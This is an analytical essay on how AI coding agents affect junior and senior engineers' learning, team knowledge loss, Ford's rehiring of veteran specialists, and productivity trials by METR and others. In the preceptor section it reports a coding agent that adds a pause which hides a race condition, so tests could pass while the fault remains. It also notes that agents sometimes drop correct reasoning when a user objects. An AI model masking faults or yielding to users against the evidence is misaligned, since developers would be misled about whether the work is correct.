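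The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and the group without it averaged 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Anthropic, where both researchers worked, published a summary that sorts participants by how they used the assistant.

| How participants used the AI | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
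|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it find and fix their errors | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Had it write code, then asked about that code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |

Weighted by size, the last three groups averaged 69%, about the same as the people who had no AI. So it seems possible to use the assistant without learning less. But the groups were tiny and people chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn.

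The programmer Sean Goedecke accepts that people learn less from a task when they hand it to AI, but doubts that they learn less overall. In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, Goedecke points out that half of the AI group spent most of their time retyping the assistant's code, and that the others were 25% faster than the group without AI. The assistant also ran on GPT-4o, which was already an old model. If people learn three quarters as much from each task but do many more tasks, they could learn more overall.

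The quiz scores happen to fit his figure, since 50% is about three quarters of 67%. At that rate, AI users would have to finish a third more tasks in the same time to learn as much. In the experiment as a whole, they were on course to finish only about 9% more, but late-2026 agents can save far more time than that. This holds only if every extra task teaches something new and learning per task doesn't fall further when an agent does all the work. The second condition looks doubtful, given the scores of people who had the assistant write everything.

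Other evidence on programming mostly agrees with Shen and Tamkin. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 55 students wrote programs with or without AI. Those with AI averaged a grade of 89%, against 69% for those without, but right afterwards only 48% could accurately recall a line of their code, compared with 85% of those without. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) found significant learning gains only in studies that let students keep using AI during the test. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cites trials with 1,222 participants in which AI help improved people's work at the time but made them worse at working alone afterwards, mainly if they had asked for solutions instead of hints.

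Differences in study time may explain part of the disagreement. On one task, the programming students without AI worked nearly twice as long as those with it, so they had more time to remember what they wrote. In the essay experiment, both groups spent the same time learning on average, but students with AI spent more of it reading. In the Trio experiment, the two groups took about equally long, so time can't explain the result. Its participants had to finish a coding job as fast as they could, which is closer to an engineer's working day than studying an assigned topic.

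Experience may also affect how much people learn from working with AI. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of patent lawyers in which using an AI drafting assistant improved the work that senior lawyers later did without it, but not the work of junior lawyers. If engineers are similar, less experienced engineers, who most need to learn, would learn the least from working with AI.

None of these experiments compared AI with a human teacher. Anthropic lists that comparison among the questions its study leaves open. Even if juniors learn less with AI than by struggling alone, they might learn more from it than from a senior engineer who has little time to teach. The tests also covered general subjects, such as how Trio works, rather than what an engineer needs to know about one company's systems.

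### Proposals for keeping apprenticeship

Some employers may hire fewer junior engineers, which would leave senior engineers with less opportunity to contribute by teaching. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said the company was hiring more highly experienced people than before because "the returns on intuition" had grown.

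Researchers disagree about how much AI has contributed to the decline in junior hiring. Russinovich and Hanselman, in *Redefining the Software Engineering Profession for AI*, cite a fall of about 13% since GPT-4's release in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in jobs highly exposed to AI. Emanuel and colleagues estimate that remote work accounts for 64% of the rise in unemployment among young American graduates between 2017–2019 and 2022–2024, and note that the rise began before generative AI was widespread. They advise caution with these national figures.

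Russinovich and Hanselman propose that companies keep hiring juniors, accept that they will slow teams down at first, and place each one with a trained mentor in a real product team for at least a year. They call the mentor a preceptor, a term from nursing. According to LeadDev, Hanselman's wife went through a preceptor programme as a student nurse, and he wanted learners and mentors to be on a more equal footing than in an internship, so that learners would feel free to ask questions.

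The pair would work with coding agents together. In one of the proposal's examples, a program was crashing because of a race condition, a fault that depends on which of two operations finishes first. The agent added a short pause, which hid the fault without removing it. A junior might well have accepted this if the tests then passed. An engineer who understood how the operations were coordinated could see that the fault remained, and could show the junior how to reproduce the crash reliably and study it. The agent admitted its mistake when challenged, but agents sometimes also abandon correct reasoning when a user objects, so the person challenging one still needs to know the right answer.

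The proposal also includes a learning mode for coding assistants, in which the assistant would ask the junior questions before writing any code. Mentors would read juniors' conversations with the assistant to see what the juniors had misunderstood. Feng and colleagues similarly suggest that juniors attach two or three important prompts to a pull request, with the result they expected and their own explanation of why they chose that approach. The seniors in their study disagreed about this suggestion. Some valued seeing how a junior had been thinking, two preferred to sit with the junior when possible, and one compared it to interrogating people about which web pages they had read.

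Either plan would take a lot of senior engineers' time. Russinovich and Hanselman want three to five juniors per mentor, while a traditional team lead might have ten, so the same number of juniors would need two to three times as many experienced engineers. If a junior submitted 44 pull requests a month and a senior spent 12 minutes on the prompts behind each one, the reviews would take nearly nine hours a month. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend reviewing only the prompts behind important decisions.

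Nobody has yet reported whether juniors with a preceptor become good engineers sooner than those who learn from an agent and ordinary code review, or whether reading prompts teaches juniors more than reading code. A company could test the use of preceptors fairly cheaply by assigning them to a randomly chosen group of juniors six months before the rest. Just before the second group starts, it would give everyone the same faults to diagnose without AI.

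A senior engineer who doesn't use AI could do much of a preceptor's job. Recognizing that the pause in the race-condition example didn't fix the bug required understanding how programs coordinate their work, and she could teach that with a debugger. But preceptors are also supposed to teach juniors how to direct agents and when to overrule them. Her juniors would need a second mentor for that, and that mentor's time would have to be subtracted from her contribution.

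## What happens when experienced engineers leave

When a senior engineer leaves, they stop answering questions, objecting to bad designs and teaching, all at once. If the team then does worse, the decline is evidence of what that work was worth, including the parts that left no record. A person's marginal contribution is the difference between how the team does with and without them, so a departure seems to offer a direct test of it.

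Ordinary departures are a poor test of what an engineer contributed, because people often leave for reasons connected with the work. Suppose a team finishes 20 features a quarter but will finish only 16 next quarter, whoever is on it, because its main customer is cutting the budget. If a senior engineer sees this coming and resigns, her manager would wrongly blame her departure for the four lost features. A departure can also make an engineer's contribution look too small. If she stays until a big release is finished, her team has an easy few months afterward and seems to manage well without her.

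Some losses also take months to appear. In the invented comparison, the engineer who mostly pairs had a one-in-five chance each month of stopping a costly design. If she left, there would be a 51% chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) that no such design came up in the next three months. In that case, a manager who checked at the end of those months would conclude that she had prevented nothing.

A planned absence such as a long holiday avoids some of these problems, but it is short, and colleagues can save their questions until the engineer returns. Researchers have mostly studied deaths instead, especially early or unexpected ones, because they are rarely caused by how a project is going.

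### Scientists who lost a helpful colleague

Oettl (2012), in *Reconceptualizing Stars*, studied 149 immunologists who died between 1978 and 2008. Earlier research had defined star scientists by their own output, but Oettl also measured how much they helped others, using acknowledgments in *The Journal of Immunology*. He counted scientists as highly helpful if they were ever in the top 20% for acknowledgments in a year, which took three mentions in 1995. Highly productive scientists were in the top 5% both for citations and for publications weighted by the standing of the journal.

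Helpfulness and productivity were only weakly related. Among immunologists in 1995, the correlation between how often they were thanked and how often they were cited was 0.17, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

For each scientist who died, Oettl found a similar one who did not die that year, and compared how the work of the two scientists' coauthors developed. He left out papers the coauthors wrote with these scientists, so the comparison excludes the dead scientists' own work and roughly measures the second term of marginal contribution, the change in others' output.

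| Type of scientist | Own output | Help to others | Deaths | Change in coauthors' output, compared with nonstars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-star | High | High | 35 | −16% |
| Maven | Average | High | 28 | −14% |
| Lone wolf | High | Average | 17 | +8% (could be chance) |
| Nonstar | Average | Average | 69 | – |

The mavens are the scientists most like Tim Mackinnon, the programmer who scored zero at the bank. Their publications were unremarkable, but their coauthors did noticeably worse without them. Coauthors who had lost a maven published about as many papers as those who had lost a nonstar, but the papers appeared in less prominent journals and received 27% fewer citations, a loss that counting papers would have missed.

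The loss also depended on the kind of help the scientist had given. After the death of someone whom authors often thanked for advice and criticism, coauthors' output fell about 15% more than after other deaths. For scientists thanked for technical assistance, the extra fall was about 4%, which could be due to chance. Oettl's explanation is that a laboratory can replace technical help more easily than a good critic.

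The estimates are less precise than they look. The plausible range for mavens runs from a 1% loss to a 26% loss, and even that is probably too narrow because Oettl treats each pair of coauthors as a separate case. The 28 mavens had about 40 coauthors each, and the closure of one laboratory could have hurt many of them at once. Some scientists may also have been thanked for their status rather than their help. Oettl often couldn't tell from an obituary whether a death was sudden, but he left out people who had been publishing for more than 50 years and found no decline in the scientists' own output before they died.

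### Inventors who lost a partner

Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018) ran a much larger study, *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, of inventors who mostly work for companies. They linked American patents to tax records and found 4,714 inventors who had died at 60 or younger. They matched each one with a living inventor of the same age who had applied for the same number of patents. Then they followed about 14,000 co-inventors of those who died and about 13,000 co-inventors of the living matches.

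Eight years after an inventor's death, the surviving partners earned 4% less than they otherwise would have, or roughly $7,000 a year, given their earlier average of about $177,000. Their patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, were down 15%. Eight years is long enough to find another partner, so these losses remained after people had replaced the dead inventor as well as they could. They are therefore more useful to a manager than a comparison of the month before a departure with the month after, because the manager will usually hire a replacement too.

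However, the patent figure overstates how much the dead inventors contributed to other people's work. Most of the fall was in patents that the dead inventor and a surviving collaborator would have produced together, so it partly reflects the loss of the dead inventor's own labour. When Jaravel and colleagues left out joint patents, the loss was much smaller but did not disappear.

They also found no comparable loss among people who worked for the same employer as the dead inventor but had never shared a patent with them, even in firms with fewer than 2,000 employees. Oettl mentions a similar result from German university departments. After the Nazis dismissed some of their members, the colleagues who stayed showed no measurable decline. So the damage seems to fall on a few close collaborators. If software is similar, a manager probably won't see the effect of a departure in a whole division's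 results.

Partnerships became more valuable as the partners did more projects together, which suggests that their value came from learning to work together more than from being a good match from the start. Baghai, Silva and Ye found something similar in *Teams and Bankruptcy*, which studied inventors whose companies went bankrupt. Inventors who depended on a team produced fewer and less influential patents after a bankruptcy broke it up, while those who moved to a new employer together became more productive.

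Members of a software team share one body of code that customers use every day, so they may depend on each other's knowledge more than scientists who write occasional papers together, and losing a colleague may hurt them more. But an engineer who resigns usually gives notice, explains unfinished work to a successor and can answer questions afterwards. A death allows none of this, and grief may also slow the survivors down, so an ordinary resignation should do less harm than a death would to the same team. The data also end by 2012, before anyone could ask an AI model for the criticism that a maven used to give.

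### Team familiarity and departures in software

Huckman, Staats and Upton (2009), in *Team Familiarity, Role Experience, and Performance*, studied project teams at an Indian software services company. They measured how often the members of each team had worked together before:

*team familiarity = earlier projects shared, added up over all pairs ÷ number of pairs*

Suppose four engineers have all done two projects together. They form six pairs with two shared projects each, so their familiarity is 12 ÷ 6 = 2. If a stranger replaces one of them, three of the six pairs have no shared history, and familiarity drops to 1. In a team of ten, the same replacement would lower it by only a fifth.

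Teams performed better when their members had more experience working together. In a 2013 *Harvard Business Review* article on research at Wipro, Huckman and Staats reported that a 50% increase in this familiarity was associated with 19% fewer defects and 30% smaller deviations from budget. Managers may keep successful teams together, which would produce the same pattern even if familiarity had no effect. But in the inventor study, partnerships ended because someone died, which makes it more believable that shared experience accounts for some of the difference.

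In the same research, the number of years team members had spent at the company did not consistently predict how well a team did, but their experience in a particular role and with the same colleagues did. An engineer who has been at a company for fifteen years but joined her team last month may therefore contribute less at first than her record suggests.

In *Organizational Volatility and its Effects on Software Defects* (2010), Audris Mockus studied a large software project and found that customers were more likely to report defects in code that developers had changed soon after people left their part of the organisation. The same was true of code written close to a reorganisation. Mockus controlled for several other predictors of defects, such as the size of a change and the developer's experience. But companies tend to reorganise products that are already in trouble, so some of the defects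 might have appeared anyway.

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss* (2016), Peter Rigby, Mockus and two colleagues estimated how much knowledge a project could lose when developers leave. They used the history of Google's Chrome browser and of a project at Avaya, which makes business telephone systems, and counted the source files that departing developers left behind. The average loss was a poor guide to the risk. Actual losses were sometimes more than three times the average, and simulations based on past departures produced losses more than five times the average. Projects lose the most knowledge when several people who know the same files leave.

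Rigby and his colleagues also tried to pick successors for abandoned files automatically, by looking for developers whose work was closely connected to those files. They picked the right person between 34% and 48% of the time, and having successors reduced the expected loss by up to 15%. A coding agent would now help a successor navigate the files much faster, but it couldn't supply what the departed developer had never recorded.

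### The truck factor

A project's truck factor is the smallest number of people whose departure would stall it. The name comes from imagining that they are hit by a truck, but resignations count too. If only one person understands the payment system, its truck factor is one.

Several methods estimate this number from version history. Avelino and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, begin by giving each developer a score for each file:

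*score = 3.293 + 1.098 (if they created the file) + 0.164 × their changes − 0.321 × ln(1 + changes by others)*

The weights come from earlier research in which programmers rated how well they knew particular files. If one engineer creates a file and changes it ten times, and a colleague changes it five times, the creator scores 5.46 and the colleague 3.34. The method counts someone as an author of a file if they reach a minimum score and more than 75% of the highest score for that file. The colleague's score is 61% of the creator's, so the creator is the sole author. The program then removes the developer who is an author of the most files, then the next, until more than half of the files have no author. The number of people removed is the truck factor.

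Of 133 popular projects on GitHub, 65% had a truck factor of one or two. The researchers asked developers on 67 of the projects whether the results were right. In 84% of the usable answers, developers at least partly agreed that the method had found the main authors, but they at least partly agreed with the truck factor in only 53%. In a 2019 study, Avelino and others found that 16% of 1,932 popular projects had at some point lost all the developers who made up their truck factor, and that 41% of these survived because new people took over. Rigby and his colleagues also concluded that simple truck-factor estimates exaggerate the likely loss.

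Coding agents weaken the link between writing code and knowing it. If the colleague in the example has an agent make another 100 changes to the file under his name, his score rises from 3.34 to 19.74, while the score of the engineer who created the file drops to 4.53. He is then its only author by this method, even if he has never read it. Some of her knowledge is probably out of date, but he hasn't necessarily learned how the file works now. If the agent submits the changes under its own account, the program could treat it as an author who will never resign, which would make the project look safer than it is. Ignoring the agent's changes has the opposite problem, because a file created by an agent would start with no author.

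An engineer who writes all her own code will look less important by this measure as her colleagues' agents write more code. The measure has also never been much use for people who mainly advise. A program that credits only the person who submits a change could easily have rated Mackinnon's departure as no loss to his team.

### Ford's "gray beards"

In June 2026, Ford became a much-repeated example of what happens when experienced engineers are gone. Charles Poon, its vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, told reporters that Ford had mistakenly expected AI to produce a high-quality product if given the design requirements. According to *Ford's 'gray beard' rehire is a warning shot for AI-first workforces* (Sellers, 2026), chief operating officer Kumar Galhotra said Ford had been "relying more and more on automated quality systems", with disappointing results. Over three years, the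 company had taken on 350 experienced specialists, whom it called gray beards.

Several outlets turned this into a story about layoffs. In *Ford hires human engineers after AI layoffs*, Ziegler (2026) wrote that Ford had replaced the engineers with AI and then rehired them. Tom's Guide made the same claim in its headline, *Ford replaced hundreds of engineers with AI*, and Shaw repeated a version of it in her conference talk.

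Ford's own statements don't go that far. The one printed in *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short* (Rosenholtz) describes more than 350 specialists added "through internal promotions or new talent". Some were former employees and others came from suppliers, according to *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026). *Ford rehired 350 engineers to fix what its AI systems got wrong* (Stan, 2026) reports that Poon said experienced people had left before passing their knowledge on to the automated systems, but notes that he was vague about why.

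Carscoops' *Ford Cut 7,000 Jobs, Now It's Paying To Get That Experience Back* (2026) traces the missing expertise to a 2019 restructuring, which Ford presented as a way to flatten its management and become more agile. Ford admitted to relying too much on automated systems and too little on its veterans. It did not say that it had dismissed 350 engineers and replaced them with AI, though some of the former employees may have lost their jobs for reasons connected with automation.

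The specialists' work resembles what senior software engineers do in design review. Ford (2026) says its roughly 300 specialists have no daily production duties and run compulsory weekly reviews to find likely failures before a design reaches the factory. They also train younger engineers. Carscoops reports that one specialist, Samuel Matt, and his team found during testing that part of a manual tailgate on the Explorer didn't work, in time to deal with it before launch.

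Ford announced all this alongside a good result in JD Power's survey of new-car buyers. JD Power (2026) counted 152 problems per 100 Ford vehicles in the first 90 days of ownership, the fewest of any mass-market brand and 41 fewer than a year earlier. The industry average fell by 17, from 192 to 175, so Ford's improvement exceeded the average by about 24 problems per 100 vehicles.

It is hard to say how many of those 24 are due to the veterans. Ford had also put engineering, manufacturing, suppliers and quality under one leader, replaced about two thirds of the senior managers in those areas, brought suppliers into design work earlier and rebuilt its software testing. The biggest improvement was in infotainment (the screens and phone connections), and Ford attributes it to better software. Ford beat the industry average there by 11 problems, nearly half of its overall lead of 23. Hardware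 specialists in weekly design reviews may have contributed little to that improvement.

Other measures are less impressive. Carscoops reported in September that Ford still led the industry in recalls. Galhotra answers that recalls lag because they mostly concern vehicles designed years ago. That is reasonable, but it will take time to check. Sellers credits the specialists with saving "hundreds and hundreds of millions of dollars". Those words come from chief executive Jim Farley, and Rogelberg's fuller quotation shows that he was talking about falling warranty and recall costs, which Ford's other changes could also have affected.

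Ford kept using AI. The veterans helped reprogram the tools that had disappointed the company, which now has more than 1,000 cameras in 33 plants checking details such as hose and electrical connections. Ford says that AI was very important to the improvement and that it also needs deep technical expertise. This supports the idea that experienced people can improve AI tools, much as an engineer does when she adds a missing rule to a context file. It doesn't show how the specialists would have done if they had refused to work with the tools.

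Ford makes cars, so the knowledge it was missing may have been easier to replace by hiring than the knowledge a software team loses. An engineer who has spent decades designing tailgates for another carmaker will recognise a weak latch at Ford. A software company can likewise hire someone who understands databases or payment systems, but nobody at a competitor will know why the company's own billing program waits eleven seconds.

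## What an engineer gains and loses by not using AI tools

An engineer's knowledge of why the billing program waits eleven seconds doesn't depend on whether she uses AI. The experienced engineers who taught juniors at the retailer in 2019 had no coding agents, and neither did the immunologists whose advice their coauthors missed. Their help shows what experts can do without AI, but the people around them didn't have it either, whereas an engineer who avoids AI in 2026 mostly helps colleagues who use it all day.

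### Helping colleagues without AI

Engineers can give all four kinds of help (sharing context, answering questions, reviewing designs and teaching) without using AI. But each now includes something that those who don't use it will struggle to do.

An engineer who doesn't use AI tools can write a context file in any text editor, but she has to ask a colleague to run an agent and see whether it follows her explanation.

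An engineer who doesn't use AI tools will have to refer colleagues to someone else for questions about the agents themselves, such as why one keeps rewriting the same file or whether it is safe to leave one running overnight.

In a design review, an engineer who doesn't use AI tools may struggle to choose between two workable designs, because she has to judge how much work each would take, and agents have changed that. Suppose a team can either patch an old customer database or move everything to a new one. She remembers such moves taking three months, so she recommends the patch. If agents can now do most of the move in two weeks, her advice is wrong, even though everything she said about the database is right. A colleague could give her a better estimate, but she will only ask for one if she suspects that hers is out of date.

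As a teacher, she needs a second mentor to show her juniors how to direct agents.

### The bottleneck argument

People who defend engineers like her often point out that writing code was never the slowest part of the job. Suppose a feature takes 100 hours from idea to finished product, and 30 of those hours are coding. If AI makes coding three times faster, the 30 hours become 10 and the feature takes 80 hours. Delivery is then only 100 ÷ 80 = 1.25 times faster. In general,

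*speed-up of delivery = 1 ÷ (1 − coding's share of the time + coding's share ÷ speed-up of coding)*

Computer scientists call this rule Amdahl's law. Even if coding took no time, the other work would still take 70 hours, so delivery would be only 1.43 times faster unless that work also sped up.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked for this pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one who never did, then compared how each pair's activity changed over the following months. They took the comparison developers' activity from exactly one year earlier, because many apparent non-users may have been using AI privately by the time the others adopted it.

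The table shows the increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, while the agents in the last column write and edit code alongside the developer. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a version packaged for users.

| Increase in weekly activity | Autocomplete | Agents working with the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
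| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

Agents that work alone added more commits. For developers who adopted all three kinds of tool, the effects add up to about 180% more commits, but only 50% more projects and 30% more releases. These figures fit the simple formula if coding takes about 36% of delivery time. However, commits per week are only a rough measure of coding speed.

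Demirer and colleagues also estimated how far extra code can make up for a shortage of human effort at the next stage. Economists express this as an elasticity of substitution, which is zero if the two are useful only in fixed proportions and above one if more of one can largely replace the other. The estimate was 0.25, so extra code helps little unless people also do more work at the later stages.

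Some of the increase in commits may have another cause, since people often try a new tool when starting a busy period. Developers who adopted Docker, a packaging tool without AI, also made 23% more commits in the long run. More releases also don't necessarily mean more useful software. In four large app marketplaces, the total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise, although three of the four saw clear growth in the number of new apps.

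The evidence from companies is similar. Chen and Stratton found that adopting agents raised a firm's pull requests by 23% but did not clearly increase the number of tasks that engineers completed and deployed. Their data rule out an increase of more than 12% in those tasks.

So the gap in finished software between people who use AI and people who don't is probably much smaller than the gap in code. But this doesn't make someone who codes by hand the better choice, because people who use AI can do the other work too. In the example, AI saves its user 20 hours per feature, which she can spend reviewing plans or helping colleagues. Someone who codes by hand has to be better at that work, by enough to make up for the lost hours.

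### When agents do more than write code

The bottleneck argument also weakens as agents take on the rest of the work. In the invented example, suppose the other 70 hours are 18 hours of design, 42 of testing and review, and 10 of reaching agreements with other teams. The table shows what happens if AI makes one stage after another three times faster.

| Hours per feature (invented) | No AI | Faster coding | Faster testing and review too | Faster design too |
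|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 18 | 18 | 18 | 6 |
| Coding | 30 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Testing and review | 42 | 42 | 14 | 14 |
| Agreements with other teams | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Total** | **100** | **80** | **52** | **40** |
| **Speed of delivery** | **1** | **1.25** | **1.92** | **2.5** |

In the last column, an engineer who does everything by hand takes two and a half times as long as a colleague with agents. But her help with other people's features may be worth more once they use agents. For example, her contacts in finance might let her halve the time it takes to reach agreements. That would cut a feature from 100 hours to 95 without agents, which is about 5% faster, and from 40 hours to 35 with them, which is about 14% faster.

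Agents appear to be moving into these later stages. Demirer and colleagues used their autocomplete results to predict the effect agents would have if they only sped up writing code. The predictions for files, commits and pull requests were roughly two thirds too low, which suggests that agents also help with other steps. At Anthropic, the share of staff's Claude Code sessions that involved design or planning rose from 1% to 10% between February and August 2025, though staff still reported the smallest gains in that kind of work.

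METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, later spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the results. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and tentatively credited AI with around 80% of the acceleration. It found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. However, the estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the analysis, and mostly concern tasks with clear answers.

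Agents still fall short on much ordinary work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research institute Epoch AI gave six models some of its own staff's tasks. None of them, including the two strongest available, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. People therefore still have to check and correct what agents produce, but we can't tell from this how many hours of checking will remain in a year.

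### METR's trials

For a while, experienced engineers could cite good evidence that AI slowed them down. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reported on a METR trial with 16 developers and 246 real tasks. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. For each task, a simulated coin toss decided whether the developer could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

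Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had reduced the time by 20%.

The developers in the METR study were the right group for judging senior engineers, but the tools they used are now long out of date. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant said that newer models already needed far less guidance, and that people still citing the result three months later would be making a mistake.

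In August 2025, METR started a second trial with 57 developers, including ten from the first. METR (2026) reports that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, and the new ones 4% less. Either result could be chance, since the plausible range runs from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because developers kept some of the tasks that suited AI best out of the trial. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Other developers refused to take part because they would have to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from joining.

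People's own estimates are much higher. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times. People may use AI to build things that would have taken a long time by hand but aren't worth much, so the speed-up overstates the benefit. METR suspects that even the lower figures are too high. Its own staff, who knew how badly developers had misjudged their speed in 2025, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

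The tools have kept improving since then. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and asked them to make a model-training program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what others achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6. This pilot had no group without AI, and its goal was easier to measure than most engineering goals. Still, if AI already saved time in early 2026, as the second trial suggests, people without it have probably fallen further behind since.

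The first two trials may exaggerate what engineers lose if they usually work without AI, though, because the participants were AI users who had to do some tasks without it. One developer in the second trial compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. Engineers who have always worked without AI may know faster ways to do so.

### The case for some unaided work

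An engineer might still work without AI to keep up her skills. Using Claude well means supervising it, which takes the same coding skills that people may lose if they leave the coding to Claude. Anthropic calls this the "paradox of supervision". It took experience for a security engineer there to recognize that one of Claude's proposals was "really smart in the dangerous way", like something a very talented junior might suggest.

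Some of Anthropic's engineers occasionally make a point of solving a problem without AI, while others don't see the need. One admitted to losing skills but expected to be able to recover them, and another doubted that programming would ever go back to the way it was.

Nobody measured whether the occasional practice helped. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, people who had AI write their code learned less about a new library, but the experiment tested acquiring a skill rather than retaining one, and an engineer with twenty years' experience may forget slowly. Even if practice does help, it only justifies working by hand some of the time. For example, an engineer could code unaided on Fridays and use agents for the rest of the week.

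An engineer who works without AI can also provide an independent check on it. In a made-up example, a month's changes contain 20 faults. An AI reviewer finds 12, and an engineer reading the same changes without AI finds six. If the faults she notices are unrelated to those the AI notices, she will find on average 2.4 of the eight it missed. If she is especially good at noticing the faults it misses, she could find six of the eight. But if she reads the AI's comments first and checks only the code they mention, she may find none of the eight.

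People and ChatGPT mostly noticed different problems in the same changes, and reviewers who started from an automated review focused on the places it had flagged.

A colleague who uses agents all day can provide the same check by reading the change before opening the AI's review, but it is hard to get people to do this. Many developers were unwilling to do half their work without AI even when METR paid them, and under deadline pressure they may well look at the AI's review first. A team can count on an unaided reading from someone who never uses AI. Avoiding AI could plausibly be useful in itself for this reason, but nobody seems to have measured how many extra faults such a reader finds, and the benefit would have to outweigh everything else she gives up.

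### What she gives up

The most obvious loss is in the engineer's own output, and how much she loses depends on how she spends her time. Of the two invented engineers from the start, the one who mostly pairs finishes 2 days of her own work a month and the one who mostly codes finishes 16. If AI makes delivery 1.25 times faster, the first loses half a day of output a month by not using it, and the second loses 4 days. At 2.5 times, they lose 3 days and 24 days.

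An employer will also compare an engineer who doesn't use AI with a possible replacement. In the next table, the engineer who mostly pairs does not use AI, while her colleagues and the engineer who mostly codes do. Her help still raises her colleagues' output by the same percentage as before. Because they now produce more, that percentage adds more output, and the time she takes from them also loses more output. The avoided losses stay at six days.

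| Days of finished work (invented) | Pairs without AI, team 1.25 times faster | Codes with AI, team 1.25 times faster | Pairs without AI, team 2.5 times faster | Codes with AI, team 2.5 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own output | 2 | 20 | 2 | 40 |
| Change in others' output | +15 | +1.25 | +30 | +2.5 |
| Losses avoided | +6 | 0 | +6 | 0 |
| Time taken from others | −6.25 | −5 | −12.5 | −10 |
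| **Marginal contribution** | **16.75** | **16.25** | **25.5** | **32.5** |

As long as AI mainly speeds up coding, an engineer who helps others but doesn't use AI is still slightly ahead. Once it speeds up most of the work, she falls behind, even though she contributes more than she used to. This comparison may overstate her contribution, because colleagues who take their questions to AI may need less of her help. An engineer who mostly codes and doesn't use AI is much worse off, because the tools speed up her main work.

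An engineer who doesn't use AI tools may also have a poor idea of what agents can do. If she last tried one in spring 2025, she remembers tools that slowed experienced developers down. Some of Anthropic's staff say they learned what to delegate by starting with simple tasks and gradually handing over harder ones, which she hasn't done. But using the tools doesn't guarantee good judgement. The developers in METR's first trial used AI for months and were still wrong about whether it saved them time.

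An engineer who doesn't use AI tools may never pass some of her knowledge on to the team's agents. When an agent makes a mistake, its user has to state the missing fact to correct it, and can then copy that sentence into a context file. An engineer who fixes the same fault by hand doesn't have to write down the reason. A month later, a colleague's agent may undo her fix because it looks like a mistake.

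She can also make extra work for others. Suppose a team has to update 20 small programs to a new version of a library, and an agent can do each one with an hour's supervision. If she takes a day for each program in her share, her colleagues will have to wait for her or take over her share. They may also have to run agents for her when she wants to test an idea quickly.

But people who use AI make work for others too. Scientific American reports that engineers can end up helping colleagues who are left with incomplete software after vibe coding, which means letting AI write the code and checking little of it. Some open-source projects have also seen more low-quality AI submissions, which take up their core developers' time. A careful engineer who doesn't use AI creates none of this extra work. Whether users or non-users take up more of their colleagues' time will vary from team to team.

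### What expertise adds when people use the tools

The largest body of evidence on expertise and coding agents comes from people who use them. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to analyse about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. The model rated each user's apparent expertise in the task from how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to check, and whether the user or Claude tended to correct the other. It also judged whether each session succeeded. The strictest measure, verified success, required firm evidence such as passing tests or saved code that matched the request.

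| | Novice | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after running into trouble | 4% | 15% (expert) |
| Gave up without writing code after trouble | 19% | 5–7% (everyone above novice) |
| Actions by Claude per instruction | 5 | 12 (expert) |

The success rates are compared between sessions that involved the same kind of work, had similar estimated value and took place in the same month, among other things. In a typical session, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Their knowledge of the problem seemed to matter more than a background in programming. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and people in other jobs 29%.

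This suggests that a senior engineer who started using an agent could apply much of what she knows. But most of the benefit came from moving beyond novice level, and experts did only modestly better than intermediate users. On this evidence, an engineer with a working grasp of the problem would get nearly as much out of the agent as one who had spent fifteen years on it.

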